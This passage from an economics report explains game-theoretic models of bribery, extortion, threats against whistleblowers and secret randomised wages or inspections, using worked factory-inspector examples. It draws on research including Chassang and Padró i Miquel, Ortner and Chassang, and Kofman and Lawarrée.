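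Extortion also matters less when the agent has other good job options. Someone who dislikes risk and could easily find another job won't accept one where hard work might earn nothing. The principal therefore has to offer steadier pay, up to the point where the agent earns as much for an empty report as for proof of work. The monitor then can't hurt the agent by hiding proof. Khalil and colleagues suggest this as one reason extortion is more of a problem in poor countries.

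The claim that a principal should never allow extortion does not hold in every model. Polinsky and Shavell deliberately allow it with a reward of $9,600, in a model where honest outsiders sometimes catch corrupt officers and few innocent people are at risk. Henke (2016), in *Essays on Corruption and Enforcement*, describes a 2012 model by Yun in which forging evidence is costly. Extortion and framing can both occur in that model because the cost of forgery makes even a falsified report informative.

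Allowing bribery is also no longer necessary if someone can detect corruption afterwards. Khalil and colleagues make this point in an earlier draft, *Allowing the lesser of two evils* (2006), and recommend using hard evidence where possible, such as camera footage of traffic offences. An honest appeals process would also help, though more against extortion than against bribery, because the victim of extortion has a reason to complain, while both parties to a bribe want to keep it quiet.

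But appeals are often weak. Khalil and colleagues cite tax assessors who demanded far too much and relied on taxpayers not knowing the correct figure or not having time to appeal. They also cite J. S. Furnivall's account of Burma, where officials suspected that complaints about extortion were malicious, so *f*, in the notation used here, was low.

### Threats against the monitor

An agent can also threaten a monitor. A company can fire a worker who talks to a regulator, and police officers can refuse to send help to a colleague who informs on them. According to research by Jean Ensminger, communities in Kenya kept quiet about corruption in a World Bank programme because they feared losing later projects.

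A threat can be much cheaper for an agent than a bribe. The agent has to pay a bribe every time the monitor stays silent, but carries out a threat only when the monitor reports, so a threat that always keeps the monitor silent costs nothing.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study how a principal can protect a monitor whose reports nobody can verify. The agent never sees the report, only whether the principal intervenes, for example by opening an investigation. If the principal intervenes only after accusations, the agent can infer from any intervention that the monitor made one. They propose sometimes intervening even when the monitor has reported nothing wrong, so that the agent can't be sure there was an accusation.

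Suppose the monitor is now a worker at the factory, instead of the inspector, and knows whether the factory dumps waste. Dumping still saves the factory 40, and an inspection still exposes it and costs the factory 100. The agency doesn't pay the worker, but exposing the dumping is worth 20 to the worker, who gains nothing from accusing a clean factory. The factory can punish the worker after an inspection. Each unit of harm to the worker costs the factory 2.5, perhaps in legal fees and the trouble of finding a replacement, and the factory always carries out its threats.

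Suppose first that the agency inspects after every accusation and at no other time. The factory threatens to punish the worker by 25 if the agency inspects. Speaking up would then leave the worker 5 worse off, so the worker stays silent. The agency never inspects, so the factory doesn't have to carry out its threat and keeps the full 40.

Now suppose the agency inspects after 40 percent of accusations and 20 percent of clean reports. The worker now risks punishment even after staying silent. With a punishment of *r*, the worker expects 0.4 × (20 − *r*) from an accusation and −0.2*r* from silence. Silence is better only if *r* is above 40, so the factory has to threaten a larger punishment than before. It also has to carry out the threat whenever there is a random inspection.

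Dumping now gains the factory nothing. If it threatens the worker, it still faces an inspection 20 percent of the time. It loses 200 in each inspection, 100 for the dumping and 100 for the punishment, so its expected loss is 40. If it makes no threat, the worker accuses it, and its expected loss is 40 percent of 100, which is also 40.

The agency ignores 60 percent of accusations because following up every one would make an inspection a clearer sign that the worker had talked. It would then have to inspect about 24 percent of the factories with clean reports to achieve the same deterrence. In equilibrium every factory complies and every report is clean, so the agency has more reason to reduce inspections after clean reports than to follow up more accusations.

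The right intervention rates depend on how easily the agent can retaliate. Chassang and Padró i Miquel illustrate their model with an agent who finds it much harder to retaliate. Their formulas imply that the principal should intervene after half of all accusations and only about 5 percent of clean reports.

The running example already included rechecks of clean reports to catch inspectors who had hidden something. Here the random inspections also protect people who report. British accounting regulation may be an example. Until 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated company accounts only after credible complaints, and it received about 4 of these a year. It then began to investigate many companies whether or not anyone had complained, and from 2005 to 2011 it received about 50 complaints a year.

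A company's own auditor is most likely to notice bad accounts, so under the old system an investigation would have suggested that the auditor had complained. But in an earlier draft, *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing* (2013), Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the case an anecdote and note that Europe was unifying its accounting standards at the same time, which alone could have produced more complaints.

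### What random interventions cost

The most obvious problem is that the agency investigates innocent people. In the factory example, it inspects 20 of every 100 factories and finds nothing. If each inspection costs a clean factory 20 in lost production, complying costs 4 on average, so dumping, which broke even before, becomes the better choice. To restore deterrence, the agency has to raise both rates to about 44 and 22 percent.

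The agency also has to keep its promise to inspect after clean reports, which is hard for the reason given in the previous section. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest building the randomness into how the agency collects reports. The worker would privately choose between two lotteries, one with a 40 percent chance of an inspection order and the other with a 20 percent chance. The agency would see only the result and follow it. Officials would then never have to ignore an accusation openly, though they could still be tempted to skip an inspection they expected to find nothing.

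This method makes it hard to use rewards and penalties, because an agency that doesn't know which lottery the worker chose can't reward a true accusation or punish a false one. The agency gives up both *R* and *P* to protect the worker.

An accusation is also worth less to the worker, 8 instead of 20, if it leads to an inspection only 40 percent of the time. A worker who needs a gain of at least 10 to make reporting worth the trouble will then no longer report, even if nobody threatens them.

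The same protection also covers people who lie. A worker with a grudge can double the factory's chance of an inspection by making a false accusation, and the factory can't tell who was responsible. Honest agents may then also have a reason to threaten monitors, to prevent false reports.

### What complaints can reveal

Threats, like bribes, make a lack of complaints hard to interpret. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that, when threats and malicious monitors are possible, any number of complaints at any fixed pair of intervention rates is consistent with any amount of corruption.

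The principal can learn more by changing the inspection rates in the right way. Suppose the agency first inspects after 20 percent of accusations and 10 percent of clean reports, and 30 percent of workers accuse their factory. It then doubles both rates, and the share of workers who accuse their factory falls to 10 percent. At least 20 percent of the factories must have stopped dumping.

This inference works because the ratio between the two rates stays the same. The ratio determines how large a threat would silence the worker and whether the threat is worthwhile for the factory. A factory's report therefore changes only if its behaviour changes, and inspecting more often at the same ratio can only persuade factories to stop dumping. Even an increase in complaints would be evidence of less dumping. It could happen, for instance, if factories that stopped dumping also stopped silencing workers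 who had a grudge.

If the agency changes the ratio as well, complaints can be a badly misleading measure of corruption. In one example by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, the principal intervenes more often and gives monitors more protection. Complaints fall from 70 to 30 percent, while corruption rises from zero to 30 percent. Some agents become corrupt because random interventions now also hurt honest agents, while malicious monitors elsewhere stop making false accusations.

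Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend that the principal first bring the two rates closer together until monitors are willing to complain, then raise both in proportion until complaints fall. A country could do this by trying different rates in different districts, though the conclusion depends on the assumption that agents and monitors understand the odds and respond to them. They suggest checking the results against a small sample of direct measurements.

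### Protecting one report among many

A regulator often receives reports about many organisations but can audit only a few. Richter and Kusner (2026) study this case in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, partly because employees of AI developers may see dangers before any regulator does. In their model, the auditor wants to audit the organisation with the most reports, but each organisation sees which ones are audited and tries to work out whether a particular person reported it.

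They measure protection by a number δ, borrowed from differential privacy, a computer science method for limiting what published results reveal about any one person. Filing one more report can change the probability of any pattern of audits by at most δ. In the factory example, an accusation raises the chance of an inspection from 20 to 40 percent, so δ is 0.2.

Richter and Kusner prove that auditing a random organisation some of the time and the most-reported one otherwise is barely better than always auditing at random. With ten organisations, random audits pick the most-reported one 10 percent of the time. If δ is 0.1, the mixed method can raise this to at most 20 percent, even if one organisation has a hundred reports and the others have none.

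Instead, they propose adding random noise to each organisation's number of reports and auditing the organisation with the highest noisy total. One report hardly affects which organisation is audited, but a hundred reports easily outweigh the noise. In their simulations, this method comes close to always auditing the most-reported organisation.

It helps a sole witness much less. A single report can raise the chance of an audit by at most δ, so when protection is strong, the report has little effect. Someone who files several reports also gets less protection, because the possible leak grows with each one. And the auditor has to know the true totals and keep them secret, whereas the private lotteries protect the worker even from the agency.

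A small δ also doesn't guarantee that people will dare to report. A regulator who audited 10 percent of accused organisations and no others would meet the standard with δ at 0.1, yet every audit would reveal that someone had made a report. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, an agent could then silence the monitor with a threat it never had to carry out. Adding noise avoids this extreme because any organisation might be audited by chance, but a regulator worried about threats should also check how often it audits organisations that nobody has accused.

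## Hidden information between monitor and agent

In practice, a factory that wants to bribe an inspector to stay silent may not know how much the inspector earns, how closely the agency watches them, or how bad they would feel about taking the money. So far, we have assumed that the factory knows exactly what the inspector stands to lose. Without that knowledge, it has to guess how much to offer, and the two can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both.

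Suppose *q* is 0.1, so the factory would pay up to 90 for silence. Half the inspectors would accept 40. The other half have better careers to lose and want 80, but the factory can't tell them apart. An offer of 80 always works and saves the factory 10. An offer of 40 saves it 50 but works only half the time, so it saves 25 on average. The factory therefore offers 40, and half the inspectors turn it down and report the violation, although both sides would have preferred a bribe of 85 to a report. Asking the inspectors for their price wouldn't help, because those who would accept 40 would also ask for 80.

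Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite analysed this kind of failure between buyers and sellers in 1983. Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, applied the idea to collusion. Their colluders are two productive agents rather than a monitor and an agent. The two agents can make binding secret deals, but neither knows the other's private information. Earlier models mostly let colluders learn this information at no cost. Laffont (1997), in *Collusion et information asymétrique*, points out that those models never made very clear why the principal couldn't learn it in the same way.

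Laffont notes that a principal can fight collusion by making secret deals more costly, as well as by rewarding the monitor and lowering the stakes. Tirole's 1986 model took this cost as given. If the cost comes from what the colluders don't know about each other, the principal may be able to raise it by keeping that information hidden from them.

### A secret wage

*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) studies a principal who does this with the monitor's pay. The monitor earns a wage *w*. The principal discovers a false report with probability *q*, and the monitor then loses the wage. The monitor earns no reward for reporting, and once it destroys the evidence, the principal can no longer punish the agent. In the notation used here, *L* = *w* and *R* = *D* = 0. The model sets the monitor's outside income at zero, so *w* is best read as pay above what the monitor could earn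 elsewhere.

The agent makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The monitor expects to lose *qw* if it takes the bribe, so it accepts any offer above *qw*. If it refuses, it reports the violation and the agent pays *k*. This section uses *b* = 40, *k* = 100 and *q* = 0.25.

If the factory knows the wage, it offers a bribe just over *qw*. The agency can deter dumping only by raising that bribe to the amount the factory saves by dumping, which takes a wage of *b*/*q* = 160. Getting the inspector to report a violation that had already happened would take a wage of *k*/*q* = 400. If bribes were impossible, the agency wouldn't need to pay more than the inspector's outside income.

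Suppose the agency pays 40 percent of inspectors a wage of 160 and the rest nothing, and the factory can't tell which inspectors are paid. Every inspector would accept a bribe of 40, but that uses up the factory's whole gain from dumping. Only the unpaid inspectors would accept a token bribe. The other 40 percent would refuse it and report the factory, which would lose 40 on average as a result. Dumping is unprofitable either way, and the average wage has fallen from 160 to 64.

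The agency can pay so many inspectors nothing because the factory faces the fine of 100 whenever an inspector refuses its bribe. If only one inspector in ten were unpaid, the other nine would refuse a token bribe, so the factory would have to offer 40 to almost everyone, including inspectors who would have settled for nearly nothing.

### The cheapest lottery

The agency can deter the factory for even less by paying more than two different wages. When there are only two, a bribe of 20 is a poor choice for the factory, because it is too small for the well-paid inspectors and more than the others need. The agency can therefore cut some of the high wages before a mid-sized bribe becomes attractive.

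To find the best distribution, let *F*(*w*) be the share of monitors who earn *w* or less. An agent who violates and offers a bribe of *t* gains *b*, pays *t* if the monitor accepts, and pays *k* if it refuses. The monitor accepts when its wage is below *t*/*q*, so the agent's expected payoff is

*b* − *k* + (*k* − *t*)*F*(*t*/*q*).

The principal needs this to be zero or less for every bribe up to *b*. Rearranging gives *F*(*t*/*q*) ≤ (*k* − *b*)/(*k* − *t*). A bribe of *t* buys monitors with wages up to *w* = *t*/*q*, so replacing *t* with *qw* turns this into a limit on how many monitors can earn *w* or less. A higher *F* means more low wages and a smaller wage bill, so the principal goes right up to the limit at every wage:

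*F*(*w*) = (*k* − *b*)/(*k* − *qw*), for wages from 0 to *b*/*q*.

With the numbers above, the share of inspectors paid *w* or less is 60/(100 − 0.25*w*). At *w* = 0, this means 60 percent of inspectors receive nothing. A quarter earn more than 80, and nobody earns more than 160.

| Bribe offered | Accept, with two wages | Cost of violating | Accept, with the best lottery | Cost of violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
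| Just above 0 | 60% | 40 | 60% | 40 |
| 10 | 60% | 46 | 67% | 40 |
| 20 | 60% | 52 | 75% | 40 |
| 30 | 60% | 58 | 86% | 40 |
| Just above 40 | 100% | 40 | 100% | 40 |

Under the best lottery, every bribe up to 40 leaves the factory exactly where it would be if it complied. To get the average wage, integrate the share of monitors who earn more than each amount, 1 − *F*(*w*), from 0 to *b*/*q*:

average wage = *b*/*q* − [(*k* − *b*)/*q*] ln[*k*/(*k* − *b*)].

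This is 160 − 240 × 0.511, or about 37.4, which is less than a quarter of the known wage of 160.

The lottery deters dumping without making the inspectors honest. Even the best-paid inspector, on 160, would hide a violation for just over 40, and the factory would pay up to 100. Colluding would still gain them 60 between them, so the contract isn't collusion-proof. If the price of treating waste rose until dumping saved the factory 50, the factory would dump, and many or all of the inspectors would accept a bribe, depending on its size. A known wage of 160 would fail at the same point. Only the wage of 400 would guarantee a report.

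A harsher fine makes this kind of deterrence cheaper. If *k* doubles to 200, a refused bribe costs the factory twice as much, so the agency can leave 80 percent of inspectors unpaid and the average wage drops to about 17.2. The known wage needed for deterrence stays at 160, and the wage needed for honest reporting doubles to 800. Garoupa and Jellal, in *Information Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*, stress the drawback seen in the basic game, that a harsher penalty makes collusion more likely. In their model with hidden information, the government must then spend more on detecting corruption, so the best penalty may be below the maximum.

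### Keeping the secret

The result depends on the factory not learning the inspector's wage. The factory can't learn it just by asking, because every inspector would claim to be well paid to get a larger bribe. But if inspectors could prove what they earned, with a payslip for example, the factory could offer each of them the smallest bribe they would accept. Its average bribe would be a quarter of 37.4, or about 9, and dumping would then earn it about 31.

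Randomising wages is also awkward, because people doing the same job would resent earning 160 or nothing by chance. Ortner and Chassang suggest varying *q* instead, since only the product *qw* matters to a monitor considering a bribe. For example, the agency could pay every inspector 160, secretly select 40 percent of them, recheck 25 percent of their reports, and never recheck the others. It would then recheck 10 percent of reports overall instead of 25 percent. The best lottery would reduce this to about 6 percent. The wage bill doesn't fall, but an inspector who reports honestly has no reason to mind being watched. Pay could also depend on things the agent doesn't know, such as the monitor's tenure, diplomas or past reports, without a lottery.

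Undercover work resembles the lottery with two wages. In Operation Ampscam in New York City, police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered them bribes to approve poor work. A contractor who can't tell an officer from an ordinary inspector has to offer a bribe big enough to tempt the officer too, or risk arrest. The arrests suggest that some contractors risked low offers, so the operation hadn't deterred everyone.

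The agency also has to keep its promise to mix high and low wages. If no factory dumps, it may be tempted to put every inspector on the low wage, and factories would eventually notice. Ortner and Chassang propose fixing the total budget first and dividing it afterwards, so that the agency gains nothing by changing the mix. Limited time for rechecks works much like a fixed budget, because the agency can only watch some of its inspectors.

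A reward of 40 would deter the factory without any of these wages if inspectors couldn't accuse innocent factories. In Ortner and Chassang's model they can, and the principal catches a false accusation only with probability *q*. If a lying inspector forfeits both wage and reward when caught, and *q* is 0.25, a reward above a third of the wage would make false accusations profitable. A known wage of 68.6 with a reward of 22.9 then deters the factory. If the agency randomises the wage and keeps the reward at a third of it, the average wage falls to about 16. The reward makes both schemes cheaper, but keeping the wage secret still cuts the wage bill by more than three-quarters.

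The timing of the bargaining matters more. In the main model, the factory dumps first and bargains later, when refusal means a fine. If it can bargain before dumping, it can comply when the inspector refuses. Under the wage lottery that averages 37.4, it would then make a token offer and dump in the 60 percent of cases where the inspector accepted. The lottery still prevents more dumping than a known wage of 37.4, which would let the factory dump every time for a bribe of about 9. Ortner and Chassang likewise find that secrecy can still help when bargaining comes first. They think the main model fits inspectors who rotate among many sites better than those who deal with the same firm for years.

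Bargaining power also matters, as in the basic game. Even when inspectors are unpaid, the factory complies unless it makes the offer more than 60 percent of the time.

### Monitors who would rather refuse

Real monitors differ in ways the principal didn't create, such as how guilty they feel about taking bribes or how much they fear prison. Ortner and Chassang give each monitor a cost of taking a bribe that only the monitor knows, on top of the wage it might lose. The agent is then uncertain about the monitor even when all monitors earn the same wage, and adding a wage lottery can make things better or worse.

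The net bribe is what remains of a bribe after subtracting *qw*. A monitor accepts if the net bribe exceeds the monitor's private cost. Suppose 50 percent of a department's inspectors would accept a net bribe of 10, 70 percent would accept 20, and 80 percent would accept 30. If all inspectors earn the same wage and the factory's offer leaves a net bribe of 20, 70 percent accept. If the agency instead randomises wages around the same average, so that half the inspectors face a net bribe of 10 and half face 30, only 65 percent accept.

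In another department, 5, 20 and 45 percent of inspectors would accept these amounts. The same lottery raises overall acceptance there from 20 to 25 percent, because acceptance rises by 25 percentage points among the poorly paid inspectors and falls by only 15 among the well-paid ones.

In the first department, each extra dollar wins over fewer inspectors than the last, so the distribution of costs is concave. In the second, each extra dollar wins over more, so the distribution is convex. Ortner and Chassang prove that if the distribution is strictly concave from zero to *k*, the principal should randomise wages, whatever the budget. If it is strictly convex over that range, the principal should pay everyone the same.

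Many distributions are neither. For these they offer a sufficient test. If everyone earns the same wage and the agent's best bribe is no more than half of *k*, some randomness helps. With a fine of 100, an agency that knew the going bribe was 30 should vary its inspectors' incentives. If the going bribe were 70, the test wouldn't show whether varying them helps.

The saving of more than three-quarters in the simple example is a best case, because the factory knew everything about the inspector except the wage. The journal version, *Making corruption harder* (2018), keeps this qualification in its abstract: random incentives can help, but whether they are the best policy depends on patterns of private information that the principal doesn't observe.

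### Learning from reports

When an agency tries a new pay scheme without knowing what bribes its inspectors would accept, the number of reported violations is as hard to interpret as the workers' complaints in the previous section. The scheme can change both how many factories violate and how many inspectors refuse their bribes.

Suppose 80 out of 100 factories would save 40 by dumping and the other 20 would save 50. If every inspector earns a known 68, any of them will accept a bribe of just over 17, so all 100 factories dump and the agency receives no reports. The agency then switches to a secret lottery with the same average, in which 60 percent of inspectors earn nothing and 40 percent earn 170. A factory that offers a token bribe now loses 40 on average, and a bribe that every inspector would accept costs 42.5. The 80 factories therefore comply, while the other 20 dump and offer a token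 bribe, and inspectors report eight of them. Reports rise from zero to eight even though violations fall from 100 to 20.

For the same reason, a drop in reports can accompany a rise in violations. If inspectors earn a known wage of 400 and 20 factories would each save 120 by dumping, those 20 dump and the agency receives 20 reports. If the agency cuts the wage to 100, a bribe of just over 25 is enough to bribe any inspector. The other 80 factories, which would each save 40, now dump too, and the agency receives no reports. Ortner and Chassang prove that reports and violations can move in the same or opposite directions even if the average wage doesn't change.

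In a study of India, Lakshmi Iyer and colleagues found that when more women held office in local government, reports of crimes against women rose, but the number of crimes fell.

An agency that already pays inspectors different wages can still learn something by sorting their reports by wage. Suppose 10 percent of inspectors earn 80, 80 percent earn 160 and 10 percent earn 240. In these groups, 2, 4 and 10 percent of inspectors report a violation, which makes 4.4 percent overall. To decide whether to spread wages further, the agency calculates that if half the inspectors earned 80 and half earned 240, and each group kept reporting at its present rate, the overall figure would be 6 percent. Because this is higher than 4.4, a small step towards the wider spread would reduce violations.

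If the middle group had reported 8 percent instead, the present total would be 7.6 percent, and spreading wages would lower it to 6 percent. The agency should then move towards paying everyone 160.

The calculation holds factories' behaviour fixed, so a higher figure means more of the bribes they now offer would fail. Factories will adjust their offers in response, but a small adjustment gains them almost nothing because they were already offering the bribe that suited them best. Dumping is therefore worth less to them, and fewer of them will dump. The agency doesn't need to know *k*, *q* or how the two sides bargain.

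The method works only for small steps. After several steps, the agency has to let bribes and violations settle and then collect new reports. The process may end at a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. An agency that pays everyone the same would first have to randomise wages for a few inspectors, though it needn't wait for factories to react. The method also assumes that each inspector responds only to their own incentives. If the whole department thought the random wages were unfair and became more willing to take bribes, the figures would be misleading.

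### Making silence a bad bargain

In Ortner and Chassang's model, the principal randomises only what the monitor stands to lose. In *Sweet Lemons*, von Negenborn and Pollrich (2018) let the principal randomise the agent's payments as well and tell only the monitor the result. They prove that the principal can then achieve any outcome it could achieve if the monitor's information were public. The expected payment to the monitor is zero, and the result doesn't depend on what the two sides already know about each other.

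The title refers to George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market. A buyer who can't judge quality knows that the owner of a good car won't sell at a low price, so at that price he can expect to get only bad cars, known as lemons. The market can collapse even though buyers value every car more than its owner does. Von Negenborn and Pollrich design payments that cause the same kind of collapse when the agent tries to buy the monitor's silence.

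In the running example, *q* is 0.1, *L* is 200 and *D* is 100, so hiding a violation costs the inspector an expected 20 and the factory an expected 10. The agency now draws the fine and the reward together at random, in secret, and tells only the inspector the result. With 40 percent probability, the fine is 235 and the reward for reporting is 80. Otherwise, the fine is 10 and the inspector has to pay 20 to report. On average, the fine is still 100 and the reward is still 20.

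| Draw | Chance | What silence saves the factory | Smallest bribe the inspector accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High fine | 40% | 225 | 100 |
| Low fine | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 90 | 40 |

The averages match those in the original game, where any bribe between 40 and 90 suited both sides, but now no bribe works. If the factory offers less than 100, the inspector accepts only when the fine is low and silence is worth nothing to the factory. If it offers 100 or more, the inspector always accepts, but silence is worth only 90 to the factory on average. Silence would still give the two a joint gain of 125 when the fine is high, but the factory can't tell when that is.

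A legal system would struggle to use a secret draw to fine one factory 10 and another 235 for the same offence, and the calculation would no longer hold if a factory couldn't pay 235. Bonuses inside a company are easier to vary. Von Negenborn and Pollrich argue that auditing already has the main features of such a scheme. Auditors check random samples, managers' pay depends partly on figures that auditors examine, and an organisation under audit may not know whether the visit is routine or was prompted by suspicious data.

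Principals can use secrecy for other purposes too. In *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026), the principal makes people work by secretly randomising who evaluates whom, though the paper leaves collusion for future research.

### A monitor with only an opinion

Some monitors, unlike the inspector in these examples, don't see the violation itself. They only form an impression, and they can't prove what it was. In *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) find that such a monitor is useful even when it can collude with the agent, provided the agent still knows something that the monitor doesn't.

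The company in the earlier example buys parts from a workshop and employs an engineer. The workshop's cost is either $20 or $40 a part, with equal probability, and only the workshop knows which. The first part is worth about $100 to the company, and each further part is worth $1 less. After visiting the workshop, the engineer judges whether the cost is low or high and is right two times out of three. The workshop knows the engineer's judgment, but the company doesn't.

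A low-cost workshop that claims high costs earns a rent of $20 on every part it then makes. The company again limits the rent by ordering less after such a claim, especially if the claim is probably false. If the company knew what the engineer thought, its best policy would be to order 80 parts from a workshop that admits to low costs. It would order 20 from a workshop that claims high costs if the engineer thinks they are low, and 50 if the engineer agrees that they are high. A low-cost workshop keeps $400 if the engineer thinks its costs are low and $1,000 if the engineer thinks they are high, so it would pay up to $600 for a false report that its costs seem high.

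The company can remove this temptation by making the engineer bet on the opinion. An engineer who reports that costs seem low gets $600 if the workshop then admits to low costs, and pays $1,200 if it claims high ones. An honest engineer breaks even on average, because the first outcome is twice as likely as the second. Selling the false report would now cost the engineer as much as the workshop would pay for it.

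But with the bet in place, an engineer who thinks costs are low, and then learns from the workshop that they are high, would want to change the report to save $1,200. The workshop wouldn't object, since a high-cost workshop earns nothing beyond its costs either way. If the engineer could see the workshop's costs, the pair would do this every time and the company's scheme would fail.

The engineer has to ask the workshop about its costs, however, and the side agreement has to reward a truthful answer. If a claim of high costs leads to an order for 50 parts instead of 20, a low-cost workshop would make that claim to the engineer too. The engineer would have to pay the workshop another $600 for the truth. That payment is due two times out of three, so it averages $400. The $1,200 saving comes one time in three and also averages $400, so the engineer has nothing to gain from the deal.

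The company earns an average of $2,050 with the engineer and $2,000 without one, before paying the engineer's salary. Collusion doesn't reduce this $50 gain, because the engineer in the example doesn't mind risk.

By contrast, the colluders in Tirole's 1986 model know everything about each other when they bargain. Tirole's monitor has hard information, which stays useful despite collusion. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues show that if the colluders are fully informed and the monitor's information is soft, the monitor is useless. The company would then have to order 40 parts from every workshop that claimed high costs, whatever the engineer said, and would earn $2,000.

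Most engineers would dislike a bet that could cost them $1,200. The company has to pay them to take that risk, so it reduces the risk by bringing the two orders closer together, say to 30 and 45 parts instead of 20 and 50. The more the engineer dislikes risk, the closer the two orders move to 40, and the less the engineer's opinion is worth.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues find that when the engineer is risk-averse, the company does best with one who is more accurate than a coin toss but not always right. An engineer who is always right knows everything the workshop knows, and the two can then act as if they were a single firm.

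### Letting the monitor hire the agent

The company could contract only with the engineer, who would then hire and pay the workshop. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues prove that in their model this does exactly as well as the best contract the company could sign with both, even though it seems to invite the collusion the company fears. They call this an equivalence principle too, but it compares two ways of organising the work, whereas Tirole's compares contracts with and without bribes.

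If the company dealt with the workshop directly, it could promise the workshop more for turning down a side agreement, but this can make collusion easier. A low-cost workshop that already expects a large payoff has less to gain by lying to the engineer, so the two can agree more easily on what to report. The company would rather keep the workshop's payoff as low as possible, and so would an engineer who pays the workshop.

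One advantage of delegation is that a workshop that refuses the engineer's offer gets nothing. When the company deals with both, refusing a side agreement might change what the engineer believes about the workshop's costs, and so get the workshop a better deal than the company intended.

The equivalence depends on secret deals being as enforceable as legal subcontracts. If they are harder to enforce, the company does better to contract with the workshop directly, because collusion is then more difficult. Direct contracting may also be better if many engineers are honest anyway, or if the workshop can bargain hard with the engineer over the subcontract. Von Negenborn and Pollrich point out that a company which contracts with both sides can use secret random payments to eliminate the cost of collusion, which delegation leaves in place.

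*Collusion and delegation under information control* (Asseyer, 2020) lets the principal choose what the monitor learns. Delegation is then best if the monitor has a large budget or the product isn't worth much. If the monitor has a small budget and the product is valuable, the principal should talk to both the monitor and the agent directly.

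## Adding a second monitor

This report has so far assumed that whoever rechecks the inspector's work is honest. Even secret wages deter a factory only if someone trustworthy occasionally checks the inspectors' reports. But an agency may have only inspectors who take bribes. Then the inspector who rechecks the work needs checking too, and so does whoever checks that inspector.

*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, by Kofman and Lawarrée, avoids this regress by making two corruptible monitors check each other. One organisation they had in mind was the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. A congressional committee had investigated bribery and cover-ups by the agency's senior managers, but outside auditors could do little to help because the law barred the agency from releasing tax returns outside the Treasury.

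Like the workshop with good machines, the agent in their model is productive by luck and earns a rent *k* by pretending to be less productive. The arithmetic is the same for a factory that has already dumped its waste and faces a fine of 100. Both inspectors see the violation and obtain evidence of it, which, as before, they can't falsify without the factory's help. The factory makes the bribe offers, and only the other inspector can expose a false report.

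Here, an inspector earns a reward *R* only for exposing a colleague's false report, and gets nothing extra for reporting the factory. The exposed colleague keeps the bribe but suffers a punishment worth *P*, such as a prison term.

### Sending both at once

Suppose the agency sends two inspectors, who report at the same time. If their reports differ, the honest inspector has the evidence to prove which report is true. Each inspector is offered a bribe of *B*. Their payoffs on top of ordinary wages are as follows, with inspector 1's payoff first. The numbers are for *B* = 50 and *R* = *P* = 60.

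| | Inspector 2 reports | Inspector 2 hides the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 reports | 0, 0 | *R*, *B* − *P* (60, −10) |
| Inspector 1 hides the violation | *B* − *P*, *R* (−10, 60) | *B*, *B* (50, 50) |

The factory would lose 100 if either inspector reported it, so it will pay at most 50 to each. Each inspector does better to report, whatever the other does. If the other reports, lying brings a punishment of 60, which is more than the bribe. If the other lies, exposing the lie earns 60 instead of 50. Both therefore report and earn nothing extra, although they could have had 50 each if both had lied. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, even though they would be better off if both kept quiet.

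Truth is the only equilibrium if *P* and *R* are both above *k*/2. A large punishment isn't enough by itself. If *P* were 1,000 and *R* only 20, two inspectors who trusted each other to lie would each take the bribe of 50, and neither would be punished. Unequal bribes don't help the factory. If it offered one inspector 70 and the other 30, the second would prefer the reward of 60. The factory would have to pay each inspector at least 60, and the total would be more than the fine.

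To keep a single inspector honest without rechecks, the agency would have to pay a reward of 100 every time a violation occurred by chance. With two inspectors, it never pays the reward because there are no lies to expose.

Kofman and Lawarrée attributed the rarity of such an effective scheme to the cost of doubling the number of inspectors. They doubted that limits on rewards and punishments were the reason. The natural way to save money is to send the second inspector only some of the time and punish more harshly to compensate.

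### Why a harsher punishment isn't enough

Now the agency sends one inspector first. If that inspector reports a violation, the inspections end. After a clean report, the agency sends a second inspector with probability *g*. It doesn't tell either inspector whether they are the first or the second.

Suppose *g* = 0.5, *R* = 85, and every inspector expects the others to collude. Every 100 factories with something to hide get 100 first visits and 50 second visits, so an inspector who finds a violation is the second visitor one time in three. Only a second visitor has a colleague to expose, so refusing the bribe earns 85 a third of the time, or 28.3 on average. Any larger bribe is worth taking. The factory always pays the first inspector and pays a second half the time, so it can afford up to 100/1.5 = 66.7 per bribe.

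In general, collusion continues if some bribe lies between the least an inspector will accept and the most the factory will pay:

*gR*/(1 + *g*) ≤ *B* ≤ *k*/(1 + *g*).

There is always such a bribe when *R* is no more than *k*. The size of the punishment, *P*, doesn't matter, because when everyone expects everyone else to collude, nobody expects exposure. This is true even if the agency always sends the second inspector. An honest first inspector ends the game without earning the reward, so reporting earns less than it does when the two report together.

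There is also an equilibrium in which inspectors report honestly. An inspector who expects colleagues to be honest faces an expected punishment of *gP* for taking a bribe, and so refuses any bribe smaller than that. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what the inspectors expect of each other. Kofman and Lawarrée think collusion is more likely, because both inspectors and the factory prefer it.

The agency could instead always tell the second inspector that they are second. That inspector would know that the first had lied and would want at least 85 to stay silent. The factory would pay, since the alternative is a fine of 100. The first inspector would expect this and, with no fear of being exposed, would lie for a very small bribe. To stop collusion this way, the agency would need a reward above 100.

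Whether the agency always tells the second inspector or never does, the factory can hide the violation at an expected cost of *gR*, or 42.5. That is well below the fine, so honest reporting fails. But it is slightly more than the 40 the factory gains by dumping in the running example, so a factory that could foresee the cost would comply. In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, the agent doesn't choose its productivity, so there is nothing to deter. Two corruptible inspectors can be useful, even without the solution that follows, to a principal who cares only about violations that agents choose to commit.

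### Telling the second inspector only sometimes

In Kofman and Lawarrée's solution, the agency tells the second inspector their position with a probability *s* strictly between 0 and 1. It never tells the first inspector anything, and it doesn't let the factory know whether it has told the second.

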